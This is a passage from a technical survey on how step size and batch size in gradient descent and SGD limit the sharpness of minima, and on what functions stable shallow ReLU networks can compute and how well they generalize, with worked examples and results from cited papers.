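SGD has a stricter condition because every batch has its own loss surface. At an interpolating solution all of these surfaces have a minimum at the same point, but their curvatures can differ. Suppose there is one weight, and the loss on example $i$ has curvature $c_i$ at the minimum. A step on that example alone multiplies the distance by $1-\eta c_i$. If the curvatures have mean $c$ and standard deviation $s$, the average squared distance changes at each step by the factor

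$$(1-\eta c)^2+\eta^2s^2 .$$

The first term is the condition for gradient descent. The second grows with the differences between examples.

Wu, Ma and E (2018), in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, give an example with two training examples and two minima. The loss on each training example has curvature 2 at one minimum, while the curvatures at the other are 0.2 and 3.8 (the paper prints half these values). The mean curvature is 2 at both minima, so full-batch gradient descent can settle at either with any step size up to 1. With $\eta=0.7$, an SGD step on the training example with curvature 3.8 multiplies the distance from the uneven minimum by $-1.66$. The average squared distance from that minimum grows by a factor of 1.75 per step, so SGD moves to the other minimum.

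For networks with many weights, Wu and colleagues define the *non-uniformity* of a minimum from the Hessians $H_i$ of the individual examples. It is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of $\frac1n\sum_iH_i^2-H^2$, which is the matrix version of the variance. For batches of size $B$, their stability condition implies

$$\lambda_{\max}\le\frac2\eta,\qquad s\le\frac1\eta\sqrt{\frac{B(n-1)}{n-B}} .$$

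When the batch is a small part of the data, the limit on non-uniformity is about $\sqrt B/\eta$. A larger step size tightens the limits on both sharpness and non-uniformity, but a smaller batch tightens only the limit on non-uniformity. With several weights, the condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary, so exceeding the non-uniformity limit doesn't prove that a minimum is unstable.

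One experiment tested these limits by training two networks to an almost exact fit with full-batch gradient descent at $\eta=0.1$, then switching to other settings. One network was trained on FashionMNIST and the other on the same data plus 200 randomly labelled examples. Their minima had sharpness 19.7 and 19.9, just under the limit for that step size, and non-uniformity 45.2 and 51.7. SGD with batches of 1 and 4, which limits non-uniformity to 10 and 20, left both minima. With batches of 100 the limit is about 105, and SGD stayed at the minimum of the network with random labels. For the network trained without random labels, leaving the minimum raised test accuracy only slightly, from 80.04% to 80.73% with batches of one.

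Smaller batches also led to lower sharpness in these experiments. The limits don't explain this, because they allow a sharp minimum if all examples are equally sharp. Wu and colleagues found, without a proof, that sharpness and non-uniformity were roughly proportional in trained networks, including a 14-layer residual network, so lowering one also lowered the other.

### From non-uniformity to the trace

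*The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives a limit that connects more directly to the input gradient. If a minimum is stable for SGD, the trace of its Hessian is at most $2/\eta$, regardless of the number of weights and examples.

For batches of one example and squared error, the reason is short. Let $v_i$ be the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at example $i$. A step on this example turns a small displacement $u$ into $(I-\eta v_iv_i^\top)u$. If $u$ starts out equally spread over all directions, with an average squared length equal to the number of weights $p$, then its average squared length after one step is

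$$p-\frac{2\eta}{n}\sum_i\|v_i\|^2+\frac{\eta^2}{n}\sum_i\|v_i\|^4 .$$

Stability in the paper's sense rules out growth here, so the average of $\|v_i\|^4$ is at most $2/\eta$ times the average of $\|v_i\|^2$. The average of $\|v_i\|^2$ is the trace, and the average of $\|v_i\|^4$ is at least the square of the trace, so $\mathrm{tr}(H)\le2/\eta$. With $\eta=0.1$ and 1,000 examples, the limit on the trace is 20, a thousand times lower than the limit for full-batch gradient descent. The same calculation for batches of $B$ examples gives a limit of $2B/\eta$, which increases with batch size.

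Ma and Ying extend the analysis to higher powers of the displacement. They call a minimum *$k$-th-order linearly stable* if the average of all products of $k$ entries of the displacement stays bounded when SGD runs on the quadratic approximation of the loss. Under this assumption, with $v_{ij}$ for the derivative of the output at example $i$ with respect to weight $j$, they prove that

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n v_{ij}^{2k}\le\frac{2^kB^{k-1}}{\eta^k}$$

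for every weight. For $k=1$ the batch size drops out, because the average displacement under SGD moves exactly as it does under gradient descent. From $k=2$ on, smaller batches tighten the bound, and larger steps tighten it at every order.

Higher orders matter because they limit outliers. The table gives the largest squared derivative $v_{ij}^2$ that one example out of 1,000 could have with $\eta=0.1$ if the derivative were zero at the other 999.

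| Order of stability | Batch size 1 | Batch size 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 632 | 2,828 |
| 5 | 80 | 875 |

The stability the theorem assumes can fail at minima where SGD settles in practice. Suppose $\eta=1$ and two examples have curvatures of 0.8 and 2.8 with respect to a single weight. A step on the first example multiplies the weight's displacement from the minimum by 0.2, and a step on the second multiplies it by $-1.8$. A typical run uses both examples about equally often, so the distance to the minimum shrinks to about 36% of its value every two steps. Yet the squared distance, averaged over runs, grows by a factor of 1.64 per step, because rare runs draw the second example many times in a row. Ma and Ying argue that SGD can never converge to a minimum without linear stability, but this example shows that the claim is too strong for stability of the second and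 higher even orders.

*A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) uses a condition that fits typical runs better. A minimum is stable if the long-run average logarithmic growth rate of small displacements is negative. The minimum in the example above is stable under this condition, and in the full-batch case the condition reduces to the usual one on the eigenvalues. The proof is harder than for gradient descent because an unlucky sequence of batches can push the weights away from the minimum for a long time before they return. It also requires extra regularity assumptions about the minimum.

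### Sharpness rises to the limit

Although these conditions only set upper limits, Wu and colleagues found that full-batch gradient descent usually ends almost exactly at $2/\eta$. They trained a fully connected network on 1,000 FashionMNIST images and a small convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars, using squared error and five random starts per step size.

| Step size | Limit $2/\eta$ | Final sharpness, FashionMNIST | Final sharpness, CIFAR-10 |
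|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 53.5 | 198.9 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 39.3 | 39.8 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 19.6 | 19.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 | diverged |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | diverged |

Training with larger steps reaches flatter minima, so such minima do exist. Wu and colleagues suggested that sharp minima may be far more common than flat ones. Later experiments tracked sharpness throughout training and support a different explanation.

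*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* found that during full-batch training, sharpness keeps rising as long as it is below $2/\eta$, which is called *progressive sharpening*. In one run, a network with two hidden layers trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with $\eta=0.01$. When its sharpness passed $2/\eta=200$, the weights began to oscillate along the top eigenvector of the Hessian, as the one-dimensional calculation predicts. After about 215 steps the oscillations were large enough to make the loss jump, but the weights didn't diverge. Training entered a phase called the *edge of stability*, in which the sharpness hovered at or just above 200 and the loss kept falling over the long run, despite many short-term increases.

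The same pattern appeared in fully connected and convolutional networks with several activation functions, and in a transformer trained on text. It also appeared in runs with momentum, where sharpness levelled off at the limit for training with momentum.

When experimenters simulated gradient descent with infinitely small steps on CIFAR-10, the sharpness of a VGG network with batch normalization rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. For the sharpness to stay below the limit even at that peak, the step size would have to be under 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, where the limit is 12.5, the network reached 99% training accuracy in 329 steps.

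In another run, the experimenters cut the step size after sharpness had levelled off at 200, which raised the limit to 300. Sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new limit. A limit set by the step size explains the near-equality in the table better than the idea that sharp minima are more common. It also accounts for the exception, FashionMNIST with $\eta=0.01$, where training presumably reached an almost exact fit before sharpness got near 200.

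No one has fully explained progressive sharpening. It is weaker in wider networks, in shallower ones and on easier tasks, so sharpness will not always reach the limit. With SGD, sharpness doesn't settle at a value that one could calculate from the step size and batch size, although larger steps and smaller batches still keep it lower.

### How oscillation lowers sharpness

Under a quadratic approximation of the loss, the weights diverge once sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, add the cubic term of the expansion to explain why the weights usually return.

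Let the sharpness $S$ be the largest Hessian eigenvalue as a function of the weights, and start at a point where $S$ has just reached $2/\eta$. The displacement $x$ along the top eigenvector $u$ and the amount $y$ by which $S$ exceeds $2/\eta$ describe what happens next. Let $\alpha=-\nabla L\cdot\nabla S$, which is positive when descending the loss raises sharpness, and let $\beta=\|\nabla S\|^2$.

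While $x$ is tiny, ordinary training raises $y$ by about $\eta\alpha$ per step. Once $y$ is positive, each step multiplies $x$ by $-(1+\eta y)$, so the weights jump from one side of the valley to the other and land a little further out each time. The gradient at the displaced point is approximately

$$\nabla L+xS\,u+\tfrac12x^2\,\nabla S .$$

The middle term causes the oscillation. It changes sign whenever $x$ does, so its effect largely cancels over two steps. The last term contains $x^2$ and has the same sign on both sides. A step against the gradient therefore includes a step against $\nabla S$, which lowers sharpness. When $x$ is large enough, this reduction outweighs progressive sharpening. Sharpness falls below $2/\eta$, the oscillation dies down, and the cycle starts again. In equations,

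$$x_{t+1}\approx-(1+\eta y_t)\,x_t,\qquad y_{t+1}\approx y_t+\eta\left(\alpha-\tfrac12\beta x_t^2\right).$$

For example, let $\eta=0.1$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=1$, and start with $x=0.1$ and $y=0$. In the continuous-time version of these equations, sharpness cycles between about 18.7 and 21.3 while the size of $x$ varies between 0.1 and about 2.5. The equations also have a balance point, where the size of $x$ stays at $\sqrt{2\alpha/\beta}$, here 1, and sharpness stays at 20. The simplified system would cycle forever, but the networks in Damian and colleagues' experiments approached the balance point after a few cycles.

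Over longer periods, gradient descent moves approximately as if it were minimizing the loss subject to the constraint $S\le2/\eta$. Damian and colleagues prove this for a limited number of steps, assuming that progressive sharpening continues, that only one eigenvalue has reached the limit, and that the higher derivatives of the loss are well behaved. Their predictions matched small networks trained with squared error on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a two-layer transformer trained on a text classification task. In some other experiments, especially with logistic loss, the assumption about the fourth derivative of the loss failed, and the predictions required a more general version of the equations.

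The mechanism also requires sharpness to vary with the weights. On an exactly quadratic loss, $\nabla S$ is zero, so nothing counteracts the oscillation and gradient descent diverges. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) constructed a simple non-quadratic function and proved that training on it converges from a large region of starting points and ends with sharpness just below $2/\eta$.

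### Averaging out the oscillation

In most runs several eigenvalues reach $2/\eta$, and the oscillations along their eigenvectors interact chaotically. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoid following each oscillation by describing only the average path of the weights. The average of $x$ over several steps is zero, so the middle term of the gradient disappears, but the average of $x^2$ is some positive number $\sigma^2$. The averaged weights therefore follow

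$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\left(\nabla L+\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S\right).$$

Oscillation acts as a penalty on sharpness with strength $\sigma^2$. To find $\sigma^2$, Cohen and colleagues use the observation that sharpness stays at $2/\eta$ once it gets there. Only one value makes the penalty cancel progressive sharpening exactly:

$$\sigma^2=\frac{-2\,\nabla L\cdot\nabla S}{\|\nabla S\|^2}=\frac{2\alpha}\beta .$$

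This value of $\sigma^2$ is the squared displacement at the balance point of Damian and colleagues. With it, the averaged path, called the *central flow*, is gradient descent with the part of the gradient that would change sharpness removed. If several eigenvalues are at the limit, a covariance matrix of the oscillations replaces $\sigma^2$, and it must keep all of those eigenvalues from rising further. If no eigenvalues are at the limit, the central flow is ordinary gradient descent with very small steps.

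One test used a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10 with squared error and $\eta=0.01$. The largest Hessian eigenvalue reached 200 after about 2,900 steps, and the second largest reached it after about 3,600. The central flow stayed close to the actual weights throughout and predicted the size of the oscillations along each eigenvector, while the path of gradient descent with very small steps drifted further and further away. The flow also matched training on other architectures, though it was less accurate with very large steps and after large jumps in the loss. The derivation is informal, so the evidence for the flow is its agreement with experiments.

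In the central flow, a larger step size has two separate effects. It moves the weights faster along their path, and it shrinks the region of weight space that the path can pass through. Because the path must stay in that region, the loss falls more slowly than it would along the full gradient at the same point.

Cohen and colleagues also derive central flows for adaptive methods such as RMSProp, a version of Adam without momentum. RMSProp gives each weight its own step size, which shrinks when that weight's recent gradients have been large. Oscillation along a sharp direction produces large gradients, which shorten the steps there. They find that these methods adapt their steps to the local curvature and also move towards regions of lower curvature, where they can take larger steps.

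This makes the raw Hessian a poor guide to stability under adaptive methods. If two weights have step sizes of 0.1 and 0.001, their separate curvature limits are 20 and 2,000. A minimum with an eigenvalue near 2,000 could be stable if the sharp direction lies along the weight with the small step. The stability limit applies to the Hessian scaled by the individual step sizes, and low eigenvalues in the scaled Hessian don't guarantee a low trace in Ma and Ying's inequality.

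### Classifiers without a finite minimum

The limit $2/\eta$ has a clear meaning only if there is a minimum at which to settle, and a classifier that fits its data has none under logistic loss. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, analyse a case small enough to follow exactly. The training inputs are $-1$, 0 and 1, and the two outer points belong to one class and the middle point to the other. The network is

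$$f(x)=\mathrm{relu}(wx+b)+\mathrm{relu}(-wx+b)+g .$$

Every perfect classifier lies in the region where $|w|>|b|$. If $b\le-|w|$, both neurons output zero on all three inputs, $w$ and $b$ receive no gradient, and the network can never fit the data. Gradient descent that starts where $|w|>|b|$ either stays there or enters the region where $b\le-|w|$. Nguyen and colleagues prove that it stays if the step size is at most $|w|/2$ and certain other conditions hold. Such a step size can be well above the threshold set by the initial sharpness.

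Much larger steps can also lower the loss. At the starting point $w=0.2$, $b=0.1$ and $g=-0.1$, the sharpness is above 1.4, so the threshold for the step size is below 1.5. With a step size of 64, the first step raises the loss from 1.9 to about 24, and the second lowers it to about 0.0005. Nguyen and colleagues prove that this happens from a range of starting points with every sufficiently large step size. Other starting points lead to the dead region.

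The step size turns out to have no influence on where this classifier draws the line between the classes. As long as training with a constant step size stays in the good region, the function after $t$ steps approaches

$$f(x)\approx(2|x|-1)\log(\eta t)+(1-|x|)\log3$$

for inputs between $-1$ and 1. The boundary moves towards $|x|=\tfrac12$, halfway between the classes, for every such step size. Meanwhile the loss and its curvature shrink towards zero, and the slope of the function grows without limit. With $\eta t=1{,}000$ the slope is about 12.7, and with $\eta t=1{,}000{,}000$ it is about 26.5. Because the loss keeps getting flatter, the step size can even grow during training. If it is a quarter of $|w|$ at each step, it increases without limit and the network still converges, to the same boundary.

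The proofs are specific to this network, whose two neurons share their weights. If each neuron has its own input weight, even gradient descent with infinitely small steps can leave the good region, and the guarantee covers only starting points near the final direction. Nguyen and colleagues also trained networks with 16 hidden neurons to distinguish handwritten threes from fives. Of 30 runs, 23 fitted the data and the other seven ended with every hidden neuron inactive.

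### Local limits and shrinking steps

Weights can stay near an unstable minimum, because the stability calculation describes only small displacements and the loss may grow more slowly further out. For example, $L(w)=25\,(\sqrt{1+w^2}-1)$ has a minimum at zero with curvature 25. With $\eta=0.1$ the limit is 20, so gradient descent can't converge to the minimum. It ends up jumping between $w=0.75$ and $w=-0.75$, because the loss is less curved there than at the bottom. If the step size then drops to 0.05, the limit becomes 40 and the weight settles at the minimum. Ma and Ying acknowledge that SGD could similarly circle a minimum outside the region where the quadratic approximation holds, though they cite experiments in which it usually ends up inside that region.

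Stability limits sharpness but doesn't favour the flattest minimum available. With $\eta=0.1$, minima with sharpness 19 and 0.1 are both stable, and progressive sharpening tends to move training towards the higher value. SGD noise can push training towards lower sharpness even below the limit, but the stability conditions don't describe this effect.

Common training schedules also reduce the step size over time. Going from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the sharpness limit from 20 to 2,000, so the final step size constrains sharpness very little. How much sharpness then rises depends on when the step size is reduced. If the network is still far from fitting its data, progressive sharpening resumes, as it did when the limit went from 200 to 300. If the network already fits the data exactly with squared error, the gradient is zero on every batch, so the weights stay where the larger steps left them.

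## Which functions stable minima can compute

The limit $\lambda_{\max}\le2/\eta$ constrains the weights, but brittleness is a property of the function the network computes. Several theorems show that the limit on sharpness also constrains this function in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, trained with squared error. With one input dimension, large steps rule out the jagged functions that fit noisy labels exactly, but with many input dimensions they often don't.

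### Kinks in one dimension

With one input, such a network computes a function $f$ made of straight pieces. A neuron $a\,\mathrm{relu}(wx+b)$ adds one kink, at $x=-b/w$, where the slope changes by $|aw|$. The second derivative is zero along the straight pieces and concentrated at the kinks, so the integral of $|f''|$ is the sum of the sizes of the slope changes.

Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry (2021), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, derived a lower bound on sharpness from a weighted version of this sum. It follows that any exact fit that is stable at step size $\eta$ satisfies

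$$\int|f''(x)|\,g(x)\,dx\;\le\;\frac1\eta-\frac12 .$$

The weight $g(x)$ depends only on the training inputs. Let $X$ be a training input picked at random. Then $g(x)$ is the smaller of $g^+(x)$ and $g^-(x)$, where

$$g^+(x)=P(X>x)^2\;\mathbb E[X-x\mid X>x]\;\sqrt{1+\mathbb E[X\mid X>x]^2}$$

and $g^-(x)$ is the same expression for the inputs to the left of $x$. Beyond the smallest and largest training inputs, $g$ is zero.

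The proof is short. At an exact fit, the Hessian is the average of $v_iv_i^\top$, where $v_i$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at example $i$. Its largest eigenvalue is at least the squared length of the average of the $v_i$. Suppose a neuron is active on a fraction $P$ of the training inputs, which have mean $m$ and lie at an average distance $r$ from the kink. Averaged over all examples, the derivatives with respect to $w$, $b$ and $a$ have sizes $|a|P|m|$, $|a|P$ and $|w|Pr$. Their squares add up to

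$$a^2P^2(1+m^2)+w^2P^2r^2\;\ge\;2\,|aw|\,P^2\,r\,\sqrt{1+m^2},$$

which is twice the slope change multiplied by $g^+$ or $g^-$. The smaller of the two appears in the theorem because a neuron can produce the same slope change whether it switches on to the left or to the right of the kink. The output bias, whose derivative is always 1, adds another 1. Hence $\lambda_{\max}\ge1+2\int|f''|g$, and the limit $2/\eta$ gives the theorem.

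The right-hand side contains only the product $aw$, so rescaling the neuron doesn't change it. The theorem therefore has no separate factor for the size of the first layer, unlike Ma and Ying's inequality.

For a large number of training inputs spread evenly between $-1$ and 1, the limit allows these slope changes if the function has a single kink:

| Position of the kink | Weight $g$ | Largest slope change, $\eta=0.1$ | Largest slope change, $\eta=0.5$ |
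|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 68 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 486 | 77 |
| 0.9 | 0.00017 | 55,000 | 8,700 |

A kink near the edge of the data separates only a few examples from the rest. A neuron active on just those examples barely affects the average gradient, so it can be steep without making the minimum sharp. In this example, $g$ falls with the cube of the distance to the edge. The limit does not apply to the steep neuron with a bias, because its only training input is the edge of the data and its kink lies just beyond that input.

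The theorem limits changes of slope, so it does not restrict how steep a straight line can be. But an exact fit must pass through the labels, which set its average slope between any two training inputs. The slope anywhere between them can differ from this average by at most the total slope change in that interval. If $g$ is at least $c$ there, the difference is at most $(1/\eta-1/2)/c$. This gives a loose Lipschitz bound in the interior of the data. In the example, it allows the slope between $-0.5$ and $0.5$ to exceed the average by 486 at $\eta=0.1$.

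Mulayoff and colleagues assume that no kink lies exactly on a training input, but very smooth exact fits tend to have kinks there. For such fits they prove a second version of their result, which uses a stricter notion of stability and adds a term that grows with the number of surplus neurons per training example. For a function with ten kinks, computed by 80 neurons and fitted to ten examples, the extra term is above 20, while $1/\eta-1/2$ is only 1.5 at $\eta=0.5$. The second version is therefore informative only when the network has few surplus neurons.

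### What larger steps did in experiments

In their main experiment, Mulayoff and colleagues trained a network of 80 neurons on ten random points, using 200 step sizes between 0.0001 and 0.5 and the same starting weights each time. They raised the step size gradually over the first 500,000 steps so that runs with large step sizes could converge. They left out two runs that converged during this warm-up and 15 that never reached an exact fit.

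In the other 183 runs, the largest Hessian eigenvalue ended at $2/\eta$. Larger step sizes produced smoother functions, especially in the middle of the data. With a large step size, the function was flat there but still bent sharply outside the range of the training inputs, where $g$ is zero. For each learned function, the lower bound on sharpness was close to the sharpness of the flattest set of weights that computes it.

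In another experiment, two runs started from the same weights with $\eta=0.0001$, and one switched to $\eta=0.0003$ when its loss first fell below 0.1. Its loss jumped, and it then settled at a different minimum with a smoother function. The step size near the end of training can thus determine which exact fit the network reaches.

The effect of step size also depends on how large the starting weights are. When they were large, every increase in step size led to a flatter minimum. When they were moderate, all step sizes below some threshold led to the same minimum, which was already flat enough to be stable at each of them. Only step sizes above the threshold made the function smoother.

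### Noisy labels in one dimension

Fitting noisy labels exactly requires many large slope changes. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) considers $n$ evenly spaced inputs whose labels are pure noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Neighbouring labels differ by about $\sigma$ over a distance proportional to $1/n$, so an exact fit has slopes of order $\sigma n$ that keep changing sign. The weighted slope changes over all $n$ points sum to order $\sigma n^2$. An exact fit can therefore be stable only if the step size is at most of order $1/(\sigma n^2)$, however many neurons the network has.

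Suppose the inputs lie between $-1$ and 1 and $\sigma=1$. Joining the points with straight lines gives a weighted sum of about 350 for 100 points and about 35,000 for 1,000 points. These fits would need step sizes below roughly 0.003 and 0.00003, respectively. In this setting, a jagged fit to noise is a sharp minimum that ordinary step sizes exclude.

The network then ends up at weights that don't fit the data exactly, where the Hessian has a second part that contains the errors. Qiao and colleagues show that this part can't be large. For a unit change of the weights, the second derivative of the output is at most $2x_{\max}$, where $x_{\max}$ is the largest possible input size (or 1, if that is larger). The limit becomes

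$$\int|f''(x)|\,g(x)\,dx\;\le\;\frac1\eta-\frac12+x_{\max}\sqrt{2L},$$

where $L$ is the training loss. It applies wherever the largest Hessian eigenvalue is at most $2/\eta$, even if training hasn't converged.

Two results about accuracy follow from this. Both hold on an interval inside the range of the data where $g$ stays above a fixed constant. For evenly distributed inputs, the interval can be the middle two-thirds of the range. The gap between training error and expected error on new data shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-2/5}$, up to logarithmic factors. The average squared distance from the true function at the training inputs shrinks as $n^{-4/5}$, which is nearly the best rate any method can achieve for functions with a limited total slope change, and kernel methods are provably slower in the worst case.

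The second result assumes bounded weights and a training loss no higher than that of the true function. Qiao and colleagues checked the loss condition in simulations but did not prove that gradient descent meets it. The condition fails if the step size is too large, because the stable functions are then too smooth to approximate the true function. In their simulations, test error fell and then rose as the step size grew.

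### Creases in several dimensions

With several inputs, the kinks become creases along hyperplanes. Write the network as $f(x)=\sum_ja_j\,\mathrm{relu}(v_j\cdot x-t_j)+c$, where each $v_j$ has length 1. Crossing the crease of neuron $j$ changes the input gradient by $|a_j|$. Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues (2023), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks*, prove that every stable exact fit without a crease through a training input satisfies

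$$\sum_j|a_j|\,g(v_j,t_j)\;\le\;\frac1\eta-\frac12 .$$

The weight has the same form as before. It is the smaller of the values for the two sides of the crease, and for the side where $v\cdot x>t$ the value is

$$P(X\cdot v>t)^2\;\mathbb E[X\cdot v-t\mid X\cdot v>t]\;\sqrt{1+\big\|\mathbb E[X\mid X\cdot v>t]\big\|^2}.$$

Wen and colleagues' construction, which has one neuron per training example, easily satisfies this limit. Suppose the $n$ training inputs have length 1 and are all corners of the data, with labels of $\pm1$. Each neuron has slope $1/\varepsilon$ and is active on only one example, a fraction $1/n$ of the data, which lies at a distance $\varepsilon$ from the neuron's crease. The slope and the distance cancel in the weighted sum, so each neuron contributes at most $\sqrt2/n^2$.

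The largest Hessian eigenvalue of this fit is $1+2\sqrt2/n$ at the flattest rescaling. With 1,000 examples that is 1.003, so gradient descent can stay there with any step size up to 1.99, even if the labels are random and the function is arbitrarily steep. SGD with one example per batch could also stay there with step sizes up to 0.52. In one dimension, only the smallest and largest training inputs are corners, so noise can't be fit this way.

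Stability excludes some functions of several inputs. Nacson and colleagues study the pyramid $\mathrm{relu}(1-|x_1|-\dots-|x_d|)$ for two or more inputs. Networks with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function. But if the pyramid lies inside the region spanned by the data, its weighted sum is infinite, so stable networks with one hidden layer can't come arbitrarily close to it at any fixed step size. A network with two hidden layers can compute the pyramid exactly, and gradient descent converged to it in an experiment. Nacson and colleagues also show that, for odd numbers of inputs, stable networks with one hidden layer can approximate any sufficiently smooth function that fits the training data if the fixed step size is small enough.

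One experiment used 100 training examples with 20 inputs each, with inputs and labels drawn at random from a normal distribution. Although there was no pattern to learn, gradient descent reached exact fits at the edge of stability with only 40 neurons. In another experiment, a network of 200 neurons learned to distinguish 512 images of handwritten zeros and ones using SGD with batches of 16. Larger steps lowered the sharpness and the weighted sum in both experiments, and in the second they also improved accuracy on new images.

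A network can lower the weighted sum without computing a smoother function, by moving its creases to where $g$ is small. In the experiment with random labels, the biases grew with the step size. Nacson and colleagues had predicted this, since larger biases move the creases away from the centre of the data.

### Neurons active on few examples

There is far more room for such creases in high dimensions. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, study inputs spread evenly through a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. The fraction of the ball beyond a crease at distance $t$ from the centre is of order $(1-t)^{(d+1)/2}$ near the edge. Squaring this and multiplying by the typical distance to the crease gives

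$$g\approx(1-t)^{d+2},$$

up to constants that depend on $d$. Halfway to the edge, this expression is 0.125 in one dimension and 0.00024 in ten. A neuron that is active only beyond that point covers a quarter of the examples in one dimension but about 4% in ten. Meanwhile more of the data moves towards the edge. The outermost tenth of the radius contains 10% of the examples in one dimension and 65% in ten.

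Liang and colleagues prove that stable networks still generalize. The largest gap between training and expected error over all stable networks shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/(2d+2)}$, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that this gap can't shrink faster than $n^{-2/(d+1)}$ for every data distribution with evenly spread inputs. For networks that minimize the training loss plus a weight-decay penalty, known results give a rate of $n^{-1/4}$ in every dimension. The table shows how many times more data it takes to halve each bound, ignoring logarithmic factors.

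| Input dimensions | Stable networks, at least | Stable networks, at most | With weight decay, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 4,096 | 16 |
| 10 | 45 | 4 million | 16 |
| 20 | 1,400 | 4 trillion | 16 |

The two bounds for stable networks are far apart, so the true rate is unknown, but under both bounds the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the dimension. A slower rate for stable networks than for networks with weight decay has been proved only above seven dimensions, where $2/(d+1)$ drops below $1/4$.

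The proof of the lower bound uses neurons that are active only in thin caps at the surface of the ball. In a cap of depth $\delta$, the neuron rises from 0 at the crease to 1 at the surface, so its slope is $1/\delta$. It contributes about $\delta^{-1}\delta^{d+2}=\delta^{d+1}$ to the weighted sum. About $\delta^{-(d-1)/2}$ caps fit on the surface without overlapping. Together, their neurons contribute about $\delta^{(d+3)/2}$, which tends to 0 as the caps get thinner.

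Suppose the true function is a sum of such neurons, each with a plus or minus sign. To learn one sign, a method needs about $\sigma^2$ noisy examples, and at least one, in that neuron's cap, but the cap contains only about $n\delta^{(d+1)/2}$. If $\delta$ is of order $(\sigma^2/n)^{2/(d+1)}$, the method can only guess many of the signs. The caps cover a share $\delta$ of the ball, so the average squared error is of order $\delta$. No method can do better on this class of functions.

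Liang and colleagues prove that, for stable networks whose error on each training example is no larger than that of the true function, the squared distance from the true function shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-(d+3)/(2d^2+6d+3)}$. In one dimension this rate is $n^{-4/11}$, and they show that no method can achieve a faster rate than $n^{-1/2}$ for the class. Qiao and colleagues obtained $n^{-4/5}$ only because they left out the edges of the data.

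### Does training find these solutions?

The lower bounds describe the worst functions that a stable network can compute, but training might not produce those functions. Liang and colleagues therefore trained a network of 2,048 neurons on 512 examples with ten inputs each. The true function was linear, and the labels contained noise with a variance of 1.

| Training | Activity of the neurons | Mean squared error |
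|---|---|---|
| Step size 0.9, no weight decay | each on at most 10% of the examples | 1.105 |
| Step size 0.01, weight decay 0.1 | all active, with small weights | 0.055 |

The error in the table measures distance from the true function at the training inputs, so a value near 1 means that the network has learned nearly all the noise. In the run with large steps, the largest Hessian eigenvalue stayed close to the limit of 2.2. The neurons kept large weights but were active on very few examples. Liang and colleagues call this *neural shattering*, because the creases cut the data into small pieces.

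The true function has a mean square of $1/12\approx0.083$ on this ball, so a network that always outputs zero would have that error. The network trained with large steps has 13 times that error, and the one with weight decay has a third less. Ordinary linear regression would have an error of about $11/512\approx0.02$, because it fits 11 coefficients to 512 examples.

The two runs differ in both step size and weight decay, so it is unclear which caused the difference in results. In another experiment, with five input dimensions, as the step size increased, a growing share of the neurons became active on only a small subset of the examples, and the weights of the remaining active neurons grew. This supports the proposed mechanism and is the opposite of what happens in one dimension, where larger steps lead to simpler functions.

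Liang and colleagues also measured how quickly the error falls with more data, using 32 to 512 examples and one to five input dimensions. Without weight decay and with a step size of 0.2, the error in five dimensions fell roughly as $n^{-0.1}$, so halving it would take about a thousand times as much data. With weight decay and a step size of 0.01, it fell faster than $n^{-0.5}$, so four times as much data was enough to halve it. The two sets of runs again differed in both weight decay and step size.

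The experiments measure accuracy, not input sensitivity, but the mechanism suggests that a shattered network would also be sensitive to small changes in its input. A neuron that must output 1 within a cap of depth 0.01 needs a slope of 100, and moving the input by 0.01 can switch it off. The network can be steep at the examples whose noise it has learned even when the minimum is flat.

### The shape of the data

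Inputs spread evenly through a high-dimensional ball are an unfavourable case. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to other distributions using *half-space depth*. The depth of a point is the smallest share of the data on one side of any hyperplane through it. In one dimension, the median has a depth of about 0.5. In any dimension, a training input at a corner of the data has a depth of $1/n$.

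A crease through a point of depth $T$ has at least a share $T$ of the data on each side. A neuron that bends the function there must therefore be active on at least that many examples, which gives $g$ a positive minimum $g_{\min}(T)$ over the whole region of depth $T$ or more. The slope changes in this region add up to at most the stability limit divided by $g_{\min}(T)$. Outside the region, the proof assumes the worst. The gap between training error and expected error is then at most of order

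$$P(X\text{ has depth below }T)+g_{\min}(T)^{-d/(2d+3)}\,n^{-(d+3)/(4d+6)},$$

up to logarithmic factors. A larger $T$ makes the second term smaller but leaves more of the data in the first, and the best choice of $T$ depends on the shape of the data.

Their main positive result covers data that lie on a mixture of $m$-dimensional balls inside a $d$-dimensional space. For stable networks, the gap shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/(2m+4)}$, again up to logarithmic factors, and the exponent doesn't depend on $d$. If $m=5$, halving the bound takes about 16,000 times as much data. By comparison, for inputs spread evenly through a ball in 1,000 dimensions, the lower bound requires at least $2^{500}$ times as much. In simulations, the error also depended on $m$ rather than $d$.

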